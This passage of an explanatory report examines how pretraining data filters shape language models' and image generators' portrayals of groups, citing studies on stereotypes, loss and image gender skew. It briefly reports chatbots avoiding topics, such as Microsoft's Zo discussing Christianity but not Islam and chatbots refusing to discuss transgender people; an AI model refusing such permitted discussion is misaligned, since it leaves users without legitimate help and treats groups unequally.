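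All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with a higher unsafe share also saw unsafe images more often in total. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers trained another model with an unsafe share of 0.6% for twice as long. Its unsafe output rose only slightly, from 18.4% to 18.8%.

Unsafe output falls fastest as the unsafe share of the training data approaches zero. Cutting that share from 9.6% to 5% lowered unsafe output by less than a point, while cutting it from 1.2% to zero lowered it by four points. The "0%" set contained no images that one safety classifier flagged. When the researchers also removed everything that any of three other classifiers flagged, they lost another 14.7% of the images, and unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. At equal set sizes, the stricter definition lowered unsafe output by just 1.5 points. The models could apparently still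 produce unsafe images by combining things they had learned from harmless ones.

Some of the effect survived further training on a small collection of attractive, entirely safe pictures. Unsafe output rose for all the models, and the gap between the 0% and 9.6% models shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 points.

### From unsafe pictures to a rare entity

In the earlier invented example, a strict filter cut an entity's hostile mentions from 1,000 to 700 but raised their share from 10% to 25%. If language models respond to proportions as these image generators did, a model trained on the filtered data would link the entity more strongly with hostility. This is an inference, because Friedrich and colleagues changed the share of unsafe images in the whole corpus and did not vary how it portrayed any one person or group.

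The way developers train models makes the inference more plausible. They usually decide how much text a model will read before they decide how strictly to filter. If a filter removes half of the corpus, they fill the gap by repeating the remaining pages or by filtering more of the web. In both cases, the number of times the model encounters an entity in context $c$ changes by a factor of about

$$\frac{r_c}{R}$$

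where $r_c$ is again the retention rate in that context and $R$ is the fraction of the whole corpus that the filter keeps. The strict filter in the example kept 70% of the hostile mentions and 10% of those about daily life. With $R$ at 50%, the model would meet hostile mentions 1,400 times instead of 1,000, and daily-life mentions 1,000 times instead of 5,000. So a filter can delete hostile text about an entity and still make the model read more of it.

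The inference also fits Brunet and colleagues' finding that random deletions, which leave proportions roughly intact, rarely changed the associations in word embeddings.

Other findings in *No Safe Dose* count against applying its result directly elsewhere. The effect appeared only with adversarial prompts. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the pictures were unsafe whatever the training data. The effect also varied by category, as nudity and sexual content closely followed the unsafe share of the training data, but hateful and humiliating pictures did not rise steadily with it. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model has to be trained on nudity to produce it, whereas humiliation depends on how a viewer interprets a scene. Hostility towards a group may be more like humiliation, at least in pictures.

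The model trained on only 100,000 images produced more unsafe output than models trained on larger sets with the same 1.2% share, so the share alone was not enough to predict unsafe output when data were scarce. A corpus contains far less material than that about a minor poet, so the number of mentions probably matters as well as the mix.

### Do large models need filters at all?

If strict filters cause these problems, a developer might consider not filtering at all. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that low-quality data, the usual reason for filtering, does not make models worse if they are large enough and get enough training.

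The researchers took a random sample of Common Crawl containing 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions. One filter kept only English pages, which left 28% of the text. Another removed highly repetitive pages and left 45%. A third required common English words such as "the" and left 50%. The other two were full filtering pipelines. An imitation of RefinedWeb's pipeline left 13%, and DCLM-Baseline, which adds a quality classifier, left 2%. They then trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as was useful, and compared the best result from each version.

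The main measure of the models was loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token. Among models with 15 million parameters, those trained on unfiltered text did worse than those trained with any of the four milder filters, however long training lasted. Among models with 330 million or more, those trained on unfiltered text eventually did better than those trained with any of the five filters. A billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text had the lowest loss of all. Results on three question-answering tests were similar but noisier.

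Large models could learn even from deliberately scrambled text. The team added pages with their words in random order, in one version up to twice as many as the real pages, and a 330-million-parameter model performed better than it did without them. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, so a model can learn that "France" and "Paris" are related if they keep appearing on the same page.

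These results don't mean that developers should drop their filters now, because filtered text was better when computing power was limited. This fits the gains that Longpre and colleagues found from mild quality filtering. For the 240 trillion tokens in a large archive of Common Crawl text, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on unfiltered text would overtake training on RefinedWeb-filtered text at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. This is a long extrapolation, since their biggest sample held 10 billion tokens.

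The paper includes a simple model of when a filter should help. Let $p$ be the share of relevant training text that supports the right answer to a question, and let $r_{\text{right}}$ and $r_{\text{wrong}}$ be the fractions of right and wrong text that the filter keeps. The filter then reduces the loss on that question by

$$-\log\left(p + (1-p)\,\frac{r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{right}}}\right)$$

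Filtering reduces the loss only if the filter keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong text than of the right text. As in the retention formula, only the ratio of the two rates matters. If 90% of the text is right, even a perfect filter reduces the loss by only about 0.11. A filter that keeps wrong text at twice the rate of right text increases the loss by about 0.10, and worse filters can increase it without limit. In a small check of pages related to exam questions, Mohri and colleagues found at least ten times as many pages supporting the correct answer as contradicting it, so filtering could help only a little.

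That argument works for facts, but there is no single right way to portray a group. The check found no pages that contradicted the exam answers about world religions, yet a page can give the correct date of a religion's founding and still be full of contempt for its followers. To apply the formula to portrayals, a developer would first have to decide what mix of contexts the model should learn.

Mohri and colleagues did not test associations or safety. None of their five filters targets toxicity, and they did no post-training. They measured loss on two filtered web datasets, C4 and FineWeb-Edu, and on a collection of computer-generated educational texts. Even on raw web text, a lower loss would not show that a model treats people better, because predicting abuse accurately also lowers the loss. Training without a filter would avoid any skew from the filter, but the model would still learn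 the web's portrayal of each group, including associations from pornography. The experiments do not show whether post-training could correct that portrayal, although *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that some toxic text in pretraining makes toxic behaviour easier to remove later.

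## How do thin or skewed contexts show up in what language models write and judge?

If a filter thins out or skews the text about a group, a language model trained on what remains might repeat the skewed associations when it answers questions. It might also predict text by or about the group less accurately, confuse the group with better-known ones, or change the subject when the group comes up. Researchers have found some evidence of each effect, but only some of the experiments involved a pretraining filter.

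### Associations in the corpus and in the answers

After auditing C4, Dodge and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering version of T5, the Google model pretrained on C4. They gave it 294,000 questions that each compared people of two ethnicities and provided no basis for choosing between them. In one, an Arab woman and a Jewish woman take classes together, and the model has to pick which is a bad driver. Each unflattering question had a flattering counterpart. The team counted an answer in an ethnicity's favour if the model chose the person of that ethnicity for something good or the other person for something bad.

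Of the 15 ethnicities, "Jewish" had the highest share of answers in its favour, at 67.1%. "Arab" had the second lowest, at 37.0%, and "African" the lowest, at 36.6%. The team then counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs containing "Jewish" or "Arab". Near "Jewish", 73.2% of 3.4 million such words were positive, compared with 65.7% of 1.2 million near "Arab".

The model and the corpus favour the same group, but Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown that one caused the other. They compared the corpus and the model for only one pair of ethnicities, and UnifiedQA had further training after C4. The 7.5-point gap in the corpus also depends on which words count as positive, and shrinks to 2.0 or 1.4 points with two other word lists. The model's 30-point gap is much larger, but the two gaps aren't on the same scale, because a model that has to pick one of two answers can turn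 a slight preference into the same choice every time.

Positive words near a group's name may come from advertisements rather than respectful writing about the group. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that "jewish" was particularly associated with "dating" and "singles", which suggests that some uses of the word come from dating advertisements.

The gap also varied between news outlets. It was 4.5 points in C4's New York Times articles and essentially zero in its Al Jazeera articles, where only about 42% of the words near either term were positive. A filter that favoured one outlet over the other could change both associations. But the team did not run the question test on a model trained on text that hadn't been filtered with C4's word list, so the results don't show whether or how that filter affected the gap.

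*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same kind of link across many stereotypes. It used two standard tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, made up of paired sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and another calling them diligent. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it prefers the stereotyped sentence, so 50% means no overall preference. For each pair, the study used PMI to estimate how much more strongly the corpus linked the group with the stereotyped word than with the alternative.

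In billion-parameter versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, stronger links in the corpus tended to go with stronger preferences in the model. The correlation was absent before training, appeared by step 2,000 and persisted. OLMo 2's stereotype scores rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining. The correlation alone doesn't show that the corpus is the cause, but Nadkarni and colleagues provide some evidence that it is. They weakened OLMo 2's gender stereotypes by swapping pronouns in some of its training text.

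### Do filters make models more stereotyped?

Researchers can test a filter's effect directly by training matched models with and without it and giving both a stereotype test. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) did this in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* with small models similar to BERT. They trained the models on about 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, conversation, Wikipedia and other text, roughly as much language as a 13-year-old has encountered. Classifiers labelled 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful.

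The team trained one model on the full corpus and another without the toxic sentences. For a third, they removed an equal number of non-toxic sentences instead, to check whether any change came just from having less text. For a fourth, a larger language model rewrote the toxic sentences politely. The team averaged the scores from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.

Removing the toxic sentences clearly lowered the stereotype score and slightly reduced the model's general ability. Removing non-toxic sentences reduced ability by the same amount but did not lower the stereotype score as much. Polite rewriting had little effect, perhaps because the larger model introduced its own stereotypes into the text.

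This is good evidence against the claim that toxicity filters generally make stereotypes worse. It is much weaker evidence about rare groups, because words for Muslims made up only 0.007% of the corpus, or about 7,000 words, and the average score combines gender, race, religion and other categories. A filter could worsen the portrayal of one small group without visibly changing that average.

A model can also get a less stereotyped score because it has learned less. If a filter removed nearly every mention of a group, the model would have little basis for preferring either sentence, and its score for that group would move towards the ideal 50%. Trhlik and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be more stereotyped, with a correlation of 0.75 across 16 standard models. Results from their third model show that a general loss of ability can't fully explain the improvement, but learning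 less about particular groups could still explain it.

Quality filters have had less consistent effects. Yahia and colleagues tested 25 models with a billion parameters each, which other researchers had trained with the same settings but different data recipes. Some recipes kept only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier scored highest. The table shows how this filtering changed the stereotype scores, in percentage points.

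| Corpus before filtering | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon's web data plus other Common Crawl text | +3.70 | +2.00 |
| DCLM-Baseline | −1.85 | +1.00 |

DCLM-Baseline had already passed through a quality classifier, which may be one reason why the results differ.

Chance may explain much of the rest. The researchers also tested ten copies of a smaller Pythia model that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values, among other things. The copies' CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points, so the difference between two models that differ only in seed would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2} \times 1.21 = 1.7$ points. By that rough guide, the 1.85-point drop is unremarkable. Even the 3.70-point rise is only a little over two standard deviations, and the study made many comparisons.

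Scores for individual kinds of stereotype varied far more. On CrowS-Pairs items about physical appearance, the ten copies' scores differed by up to 19 points, compared with about 4 points on the whole test. To detect a filter's effect on one small group, researchers would probably have to train many copies of each model, which is expensive.

Neither study trained a large modern language model with and without a toxicity filter and compared the stereotypes in the two versions, and neither looked at groups that are rare in the corpus. OpenAI did publish a comparison of an image generator, DALL·E 2, with and without a filter.

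### Predicting text by and about different groups

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, using Perspective API to remove documents that scored above one of three very low toxicity thresholds. Only 0.6% of C4 scored 0.5 or more, so the strictest filter, at 0.05, mostly removed text that few people would call toxic.

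The table shows how often toxic and harmless prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. It also shows each model's loss on the least and most toxic documents in a held-out part of C4.

| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts | Loss, least toxic text | Loss, most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added filter | 100% | 87% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
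| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The strictest filter raised the loss on the least toxic text by 0.17, so the model gave each correct token about 16% less probability on average. The filter had its intended effect on the most toxic text, where the loss rose by 0.9 and the probability fell by nearly 60%.

Welbl and colleagues then measured the loss on sentences about different groups, mostly from Wikipedia, and on tweets in two dialects. These are the losses without the added filter:

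| Text | Loss |
|---|---|
| Sentences about female actors | 3.414 |
| Sentences about male actors | 3.412 |
| Sentences about Hispanic Americans | 3.46 |
| Sentences about European Americans | 3.68 |
| Tweets in African American English | 5.53 |
| Tweets in white-aligned English | 4.77 |

Filtering raised the loss for every group, but more for female than for male actors, more for minority ethnic groups than for European Americans, and more for African American English than for white-aligned English. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for Hispanic Americans, even though the unfiltered model had predicted text about them better than text about any other group. The filter therefore created new differences and enlarged old ones. Welbl and colleagues show the size of each increase only on a chart.

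This is the most direct evidence that a toxicity filter on pretraining data makes a language model worse at handling text about some groups. The sentences came from an encyclopedia, so the model got worse at predicting ordinary, respectful writing. But the experiment did not include a model trained on a random 22% of C4, so some of the uneven loss may come from having less text, which could hurt predictions most for subjects that were already rare.

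The experiment also tested how well the models' internal representations could be used to detect toxic text. A simple classifier built on the unfiltered model's representations had an F1 score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.73 for the model with the strictest filter, in line with the loss of detection ability that Longpre and colleagues later found.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern with much bigger numbers, but none of their methods filtered pretraining data. They started with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and tried four ways of making the finished model less toxic:

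- DAPT trains the model further on non-toxic comments.
- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity as it writes.
- GeDi combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text.
- Output filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic one.

The team measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. PPLM multiplied it by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". GPT-2's perplexity was initially about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English, and GeDi's strongest setting raised that ratio to almost 400. The tweets in the two dialects were versions of the same messages, so differences in subject cannot explain the gap.

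The 400-fold figure comes from an extreme setting of a method that interferes with every word the model writes, so it is not a good estimate of the harm from a pretraining filter. Both studies rely on toxicity classifiers or labels that treat dialect and identity words as signs of abuse. These tools push the model away from the same kinds of text whether developers use them before, during or after training.

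### What loss cannot detect

A small increase in loss doesn't mean that a filter did little damage. Welbl and colleagues prove this for output filters. Suppose that a filter lets through every acceptable text and, with probability $\epsilon$, lets through a text that it considers toxic. For a document of $n$ tokens, the filter can raise the loss per token by at most

$$\frac{-\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

If a filter blocked all but one in 100 million texts mentioning a particular religion, the loss on a 200-token article about that religion would rise by no more than $18.4/200$, or about 0.09 per token. That is roughly half of what the strictest training filter added on harmless text, yet the system would almost never write about the religion.

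Loss can understate how rarely a model would raise a subject itself, because it tests how well the model continues a text that somebody else has started. An unlikely subject raises the loss only once, and averaging over the whole document makes that increase look small. Welbl and colleagues' proof of this applies to filters on a model's output and doesn't strictly cover training filters. But a model that perfectly learned a filtered corpus would behave like an unfiltered model with the same filter on its output, so they advise the same caution for both.

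### Rare concepts share internal directions

Thin data may also make a model fail to keep a concept separate from others. Many researchers think networks represent concepts as directions in a space of internal activity. If a network has more concepts than dimensions, some of these directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied whether the amount of training data affects which concepts overlap in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*.

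They define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another concept's direction.

For example, a model might have to fit a large religion, a small religious community and football into two dimensions. If it spaces them evenly, with 60 degrees between neighbouring lines, each concept has an entanglement of $\cos 60°$, or 0.5. If it puts the two religions only 20 degrees apart and football 80 degrees from both, football's entanglement falls to 0.17 and that of the religions rises to 0.94. Changing how the model treats the small community would then change how it treats the large religion almost as much.

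Li and colleagues tested the idea on a tiny network with four internal dimensions. The training data came from three artificial sources, each producing four distinct sequences, so the network had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. Even perfect spacing would give an entanglement of 0.43, and the actual average was around 0.8. When one source contributed only a small share of the data, its sequences were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the average.

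For a more realistic test, the team trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. They raised 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models at each level. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise toxic text from the activity in different parts of each network, but did not measure entanglement in these models. The probes' average accuracy was only 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher with 25% 4chan text than with none, but the model with 4chan text also had more parts that were especially good at separating toxic from harmless text.

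Those parts are useful for steering, which shifts a model's internal activity while it writes. The team steered the models away from toxicity. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), a common post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows Perspective API's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for continuations of prompts that often concern minority groups. The loss on ordinary text measures how much each treatment damaged the model.

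| 4chan share | Treatment | Toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 0% | DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak steering | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium steering | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong steering | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| 10% | DPO | 27.5 | 2.73 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it. With weak steering, it was less than half as toxic as the other model, at almost the same loss. The benefit was greatest when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and shrank at higher shares.

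The concept in these experiments was toxicity, not a social group. A village or a small religious community could plausibly also get a less distinct representation when a filter removes most of the text about it, but that is an extrapolation from a network with four dimensions. The Olmo results also have other possible explanations, since the models trained on 4chan text were trained on more text overall.

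If nearly all of a model's training text about a group is hostile, the model could represent the group distinctly and still associate it with contempt. For an entity that is both rare and badly portrayed, more text would help the model distinguish it from others, but only more varied text would help correct the negative association.

### Changing the subject and narrowing it

Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare text from the detoxified models with text from the original GPT-2. The prompts were the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect. For prompts in African American English, workers judged all the detoxified models worse than GPT-2 at staying on topic, and the drop was larger than for white-aligned English. One prompt described confronting a man who was being disrespectful to a woman, and a detoxified model's continuation shifted to heaven and Michigan.

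Xu and colleagues also cite Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam. Zo is a clear example of avoidance in a released product, but it doesn't show that anything was missing from the model's pretraining data, because a rule that blocks certain words can produce the same behaviour.

The best evidence, though limited, suggests that filtering training data does not make models avoid a prompt's topic. When people rated how well continuations matched their prompts in style and topic, Welbl and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 0.92 out of 1, and the model trained with the strictest filter scored 0.90. The ratings were not broken down by group, so the change could be larger for a few groups.

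The detoxified models still wrote about gay people, sometimes warmly. One continuation recommended a city for "a gay and lesbian weekend break", and Perspective API scored it at 0.80 for toxicity. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay", up from 4.1% without the filter. The filter had made other high-scoring text rarer, so harmless text that Perspective wrongly scores as toxic could make up a larger share of the high-scoring outputs. The increase therefore doesn't show that the filtered model wrote about gay people seven times as often. One of the researchers checked 50 outputs and judged 32% to be false positives and 34% toxic, with the rest unclear.

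A model may also keep writing about a group but in a narrower range of situations. *The FineWeb Datasets* shows how this could begin in the data. In FineWeb, the words associated with "woman" included "life", "love", "dating" and "family". In the educationally filtered FineWeb-Edu, they were "pregnancy", "cancer", "mother", "children" and "family". The filter probably removed a lot of dating spam, which is useful, but the remaining text presents women largely as patients and mothers. This comparison covers only the two datasets, not what models trained on them write.

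### Why post-training hides the cause

People mostly use assistants rather than base models, but post-training can create, hide or reverse the effects of pretraining data. Asking an assistant about a rarely mentioned group and looking for gaps may therefore not show those effects accurately.

In Li and colleagues' results, the model trained with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it before post-training (49.5 versus 41.4), but less toxic after DPO (27.5 versus 38.9). A researcher who saw only the finished models would wrongly conclude that the corpus with 4chan text was the less toxic one.

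Stereotypes seem to be more persistent. Yahia and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of three small open models from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. Post-training changed the strength of their stereotypes only modestly. Stereotyped preferences about professions grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5 but shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2.

The team also added noise to a model's internal representation of the group's name, which weakened its preference for the stereotyped sentence. They then restored the original activity at one point in the network and measured how much of the preference returned. Activity copied from the post-trained version restored the base model's preference about as well as the base model's own activity did, and activity copied from the base model worked similarly well in the post-trained version. Post-training had apparently left the underlying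 associations in place.

These tests measure which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability. An assistant can rank the sentences the same way and still not call anyone lazy in conversation. The results therefore suggest that skewed associations from pretraining can remain in an assistant without showing up in its ordinary answers.

Researchers can test whether a bias comes from pretraining or post-training by swapping the instruction data used in post-training between base models. A bias that stays with the base model after the swap comes from pretraining, while one that moves with the instruction data comes from post-training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes such an experiment with two base models, OLMo and T5, and two sets of instruction data. The researchers also repeated the post-training with different random seeds to see how much the results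 varied by chance. They studied errors of reasoning, such as accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. According to Yahia and colleagues, the researchers found that these errors came mainly from pretraining.

Even this design can't isolate the effect of a filter. OLMo and T5 differ in data, architecture and much else, so an effect attributed to "pretraining" could come from any of those differences. To attribute a bias to a filter, researchers need base models that differ only in the filter, and developers of commercial models don't release such pairs.

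The guardrails around a chatbot make the source of a skewed response even harder to identify. Stranisci and colleagues found that two of the three guardrails they tested agreed moderately with C4's word list about which sentences to flag, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The third agreed less, at 0.25. A chatbot's refusal to discuss transgender people can look the same to users whether the base model was trained on too little text about them, post-training taught it to be cautious, or a guardrail blocked a good answer.

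## What has filtering done to the people shown by image generators?

In 2022, OpenAI published a test of the filters for DALL·E 2, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. The company trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full collection of pictures and the other on what remained after OpenAI had filtered out graphic violence and sexual content.

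The filtered model produced less explicit and violent material, as intended. For the prompt "military protest", it almost never drew guns. But filtering also changed which people appeared in the images. For "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced almost only men.

### Why the filters removed more pictures of women

The filters were image classifiers. OpenAI's staff began with a few hundred examples for each category, then had people label more pictures to correct the classifiers' mistakes. They set the thresholds to catch nearly all the unwanted pictures, even if that meant many false positives, because a developer can add data later but has trouble removing what a model has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the collection, and most of those pictures did not violate the company's content policy.

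OpenAI counted words in the captions to see what the filters had removed. They had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% but "man" by only 6%.

OpenAI suggested two causes. The collection may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more pictures of women. The classifiers may also have been biased because of how the staff built them or defined the categories. OpenAI did not measure how much each cause contributed, but many of the removed pictures were harmless, so classifier bias could have contributed a lot.

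Evidence from another collection suggests that some groups appear disproportionately in sexual pictures. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) retrieved the 100 pictures closest to captions such as "Japan body" from LAION-2B-en, a public collection used to train Stable Diffusion. More than 90% of the pictures for Japan were explicit, compared with a global average of 22%. A perfect nudity filter would therefore leave fewer than 10 of the 100 pictures for Japan, but 78 for the average country. The word "body" invites nudity, so these rates don't apply to all pictures of Japanese people.

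### Can the caption counts explain the pictures?

The filters kept 86% of the mentions of "woman" and 94% of those of "man", so the ratio of women to men fell by about 9%. Suppose the unfiltered collection had 100 pictures of chief executives, 80 of men and 20 of women. The filters would leave about 75 men and 17 women, lowering women's share from 20% to just under 19%. That drop is too small to make a model that copies the proportions in its training data draw almost only men.

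The filters may have removed more women from the training pictures most relevant to the prompt, or the model may have amplified a small change. Chance could also have played a part. OpenAI called its observations of the models' pictures anecdotal, did not say how many pictures it had generated, and reported on only one pair of models.

Comparing training data with generated pictures is harder than it looks. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion. They generated 500 pictures for each occupation with each of four prompts, then compared these with training pictures whose captions named the occupation. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification of bias is

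$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but 10% of those in the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. But captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The prompts never mentioned gender, and among engineers whose training captions didn't either, only 10% were women, the same as in the generated pictures.

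The apparent amplification shrank as the researchers made the captions and prompts more alike:

| Training captions used | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 |
| Those worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Those worded most like the prompts, without gender words | 4.35 |
| Any that name the occupation, also used as the prompts | 0.68 |

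The last figure is low partly because many captions state the person's gender and the model follows them. For captions that don't state gender, the figure was 2.05 points.

This criticism applies to predicting the models' pictures from the caption counts, but it doesn't undermine OpenAI's main comparison, which was between two models given the same prompt. A caption containing "woman" states a gender, unlike the prompt "a ceo", so the 14% and 6% may be a poor guide to the pictures that mattered for that prompt.

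Seshadri and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can reverse a result. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. OpenAI's post gives a gender result for only one prompt, so the size of the filters' effect on other prompts is unknown.

### How OpenAI repaired the skew

OpenAI tried to undo the skew by giving more weight in training to the kinds of pictures that the filters had thinned out. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs from a collection that was half cats and half dogs, leaving two-thirds cats. Doubling the training loss for every dog picture restores the balance, because the model learns as if each one appeared twice.

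In a real collection, nobody knows in advance which categories need more weight. So OpenAI trained a classifier on equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered collections to estimate which collection a picture came from. The weight of picture $x$ is the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, its weight is $0.8/0.2 = 4$. For the cats and dogs, an ideal classifier that could recognise only the animal would give these weights:

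| Animal | Share before | Share after | Chance of "unfiltered" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 50% | 67% | 43% | 0.75 |
| Dog | 50% | 33% | 60% | 1.5 |

A dog picture correctly gets twice the weight of a cat picture. The weights are proportional to $1/r_c$, the correction that follows from the retention formula, but the developer doesn't have to know the retention rates or name the categories.

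The method needs a fairly crude classifier. A classifier that could predict exactly which pictures the filters remove would give every remaining picture the same weight, because all of them had passed the filters, and the method would correct nothing. OpenAI therefore built a simple classifier on a small version of CLIP, its model for matching pictures with text. This classifier could detect broad categories but not predict the filters' decision on each picture.

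OpenAI then trained the filtered model further using the weights. On the biased examples found earlier, its pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered model. When the company recounted the captions with the weights applied, the changes for "woman" and "man" were down to about 1% each. Counting captions is a fairly independent check, because the classifier had looked only at pictures. But it measures the training data, and OpenAI gave no figures for the generated pictures.

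The repair aimed to remove only the bias that the filters had added. The unfiltered model already drew more men than women for "a ceo", so a perfect repair would still leave the model with that original bias.

### What weights cannot restore

No weight can bring back pictures of a community's weddings if the filter removed them all. If a few remain, heavy weights can restore their share, but the model then depends on a handful of examples. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many equally weighted pictures would be as informative as a weighted set:

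$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose 1,000 pictures of a community remain after filtering, 990 of protests, each weighted 1, and 10 of weddings, each weighted 100. Weddings make up about half of the weighted total, but the effective number of pictures is only about 39. If one of the ten weddings took place in a car park, the model would learn that a tenth of the community's weddings take place in car parks.

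Heavy weights might also make a model copy its training pictures. In the same post, OpenAI reports that predecessors of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training pictures almost exactly, and that these pictures had many near-copies in the collection. A weight of 100 works much like repeating a picture 100 times, so it could have a similar effect, but this is an inference that OpenAI did not test.

To stop the copying, OpenAI removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the collection, about five times as much as the filters for sex and violence removed. People slightly preferred the pictures from a model trained on the smaller collection, but the post doesn't report how removing near-duplicates changed the frequency of "woman" or "man".

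The repair is also likely to work less well for rare entities, because a crude classifier that can detect a drop in pictures of women would probably miss the loss of most pictures of one village's festival.

### Looser filters for DALL·E 3

For the next version, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), it relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual content and hateful images, which increased the amount of training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women. The card names the same two causes of that bias as the 2022 post but doesn't give figures for how much it fell.

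Relaxing a filter can avoid the problem of weighting, since it keeps more real pictures instead of giving extra weight to the few that pass a stricter filter. It may also let in more suggestive pictures. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive images from innocent prompts, especially images of women. One such prompt described a shocked woman named Sarah with her mouth wide open. The DALL·E 3 system card doesn't say whether the looser filters contributed. OpenAI responded by detecting such images after generation and generating them again while steering the model away from sexual content.

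OpenAI found that DALL·E 3 tended by default to show people who looked white, female and young. But OpenAI's later *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that 86% of the people DALL·E 3 drew were male. The two results come from different prompts. The first relied partly on requests from trial users, while the second used prompts that left gender open, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person". ChatGPT also rewrote users' prompts before DALL·E 3 received them, and OpenAI had adjusted the rewriting to make the people in images more diverse. Neither result isolates the effect of the training data.

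The image generator in GPT-4o, DALL·E 3's successor, produced men in 79% of pictures of individuals. For more than half of the prompts, all 20 pictures showed people of the same gender. OpenAI proposed post-training remedies, such as adding more diverse examples. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the company still filtered explicit pictures from the training data, but its addendum doesn't compare models with and without that filter.

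OpenAI's more recent reports contain less on the subject. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) mentions "rigorous filtering" and safety classifiers for training data. Neither that report nor the *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports which groups of people the models tend to draw, or whether filtering affects this. Outsiders can test the finished products, but such tests can't isolate the effect of a filter. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, analysed 1,344 pictures from DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion and found gender bias that varied with the prompt and the platform. Friedrich and colleagues did isolate the effect of training data by using matched training runs, but they studied how often the models produced unsafe pictures.

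### Stable Diffusion with and without an adult-content filter

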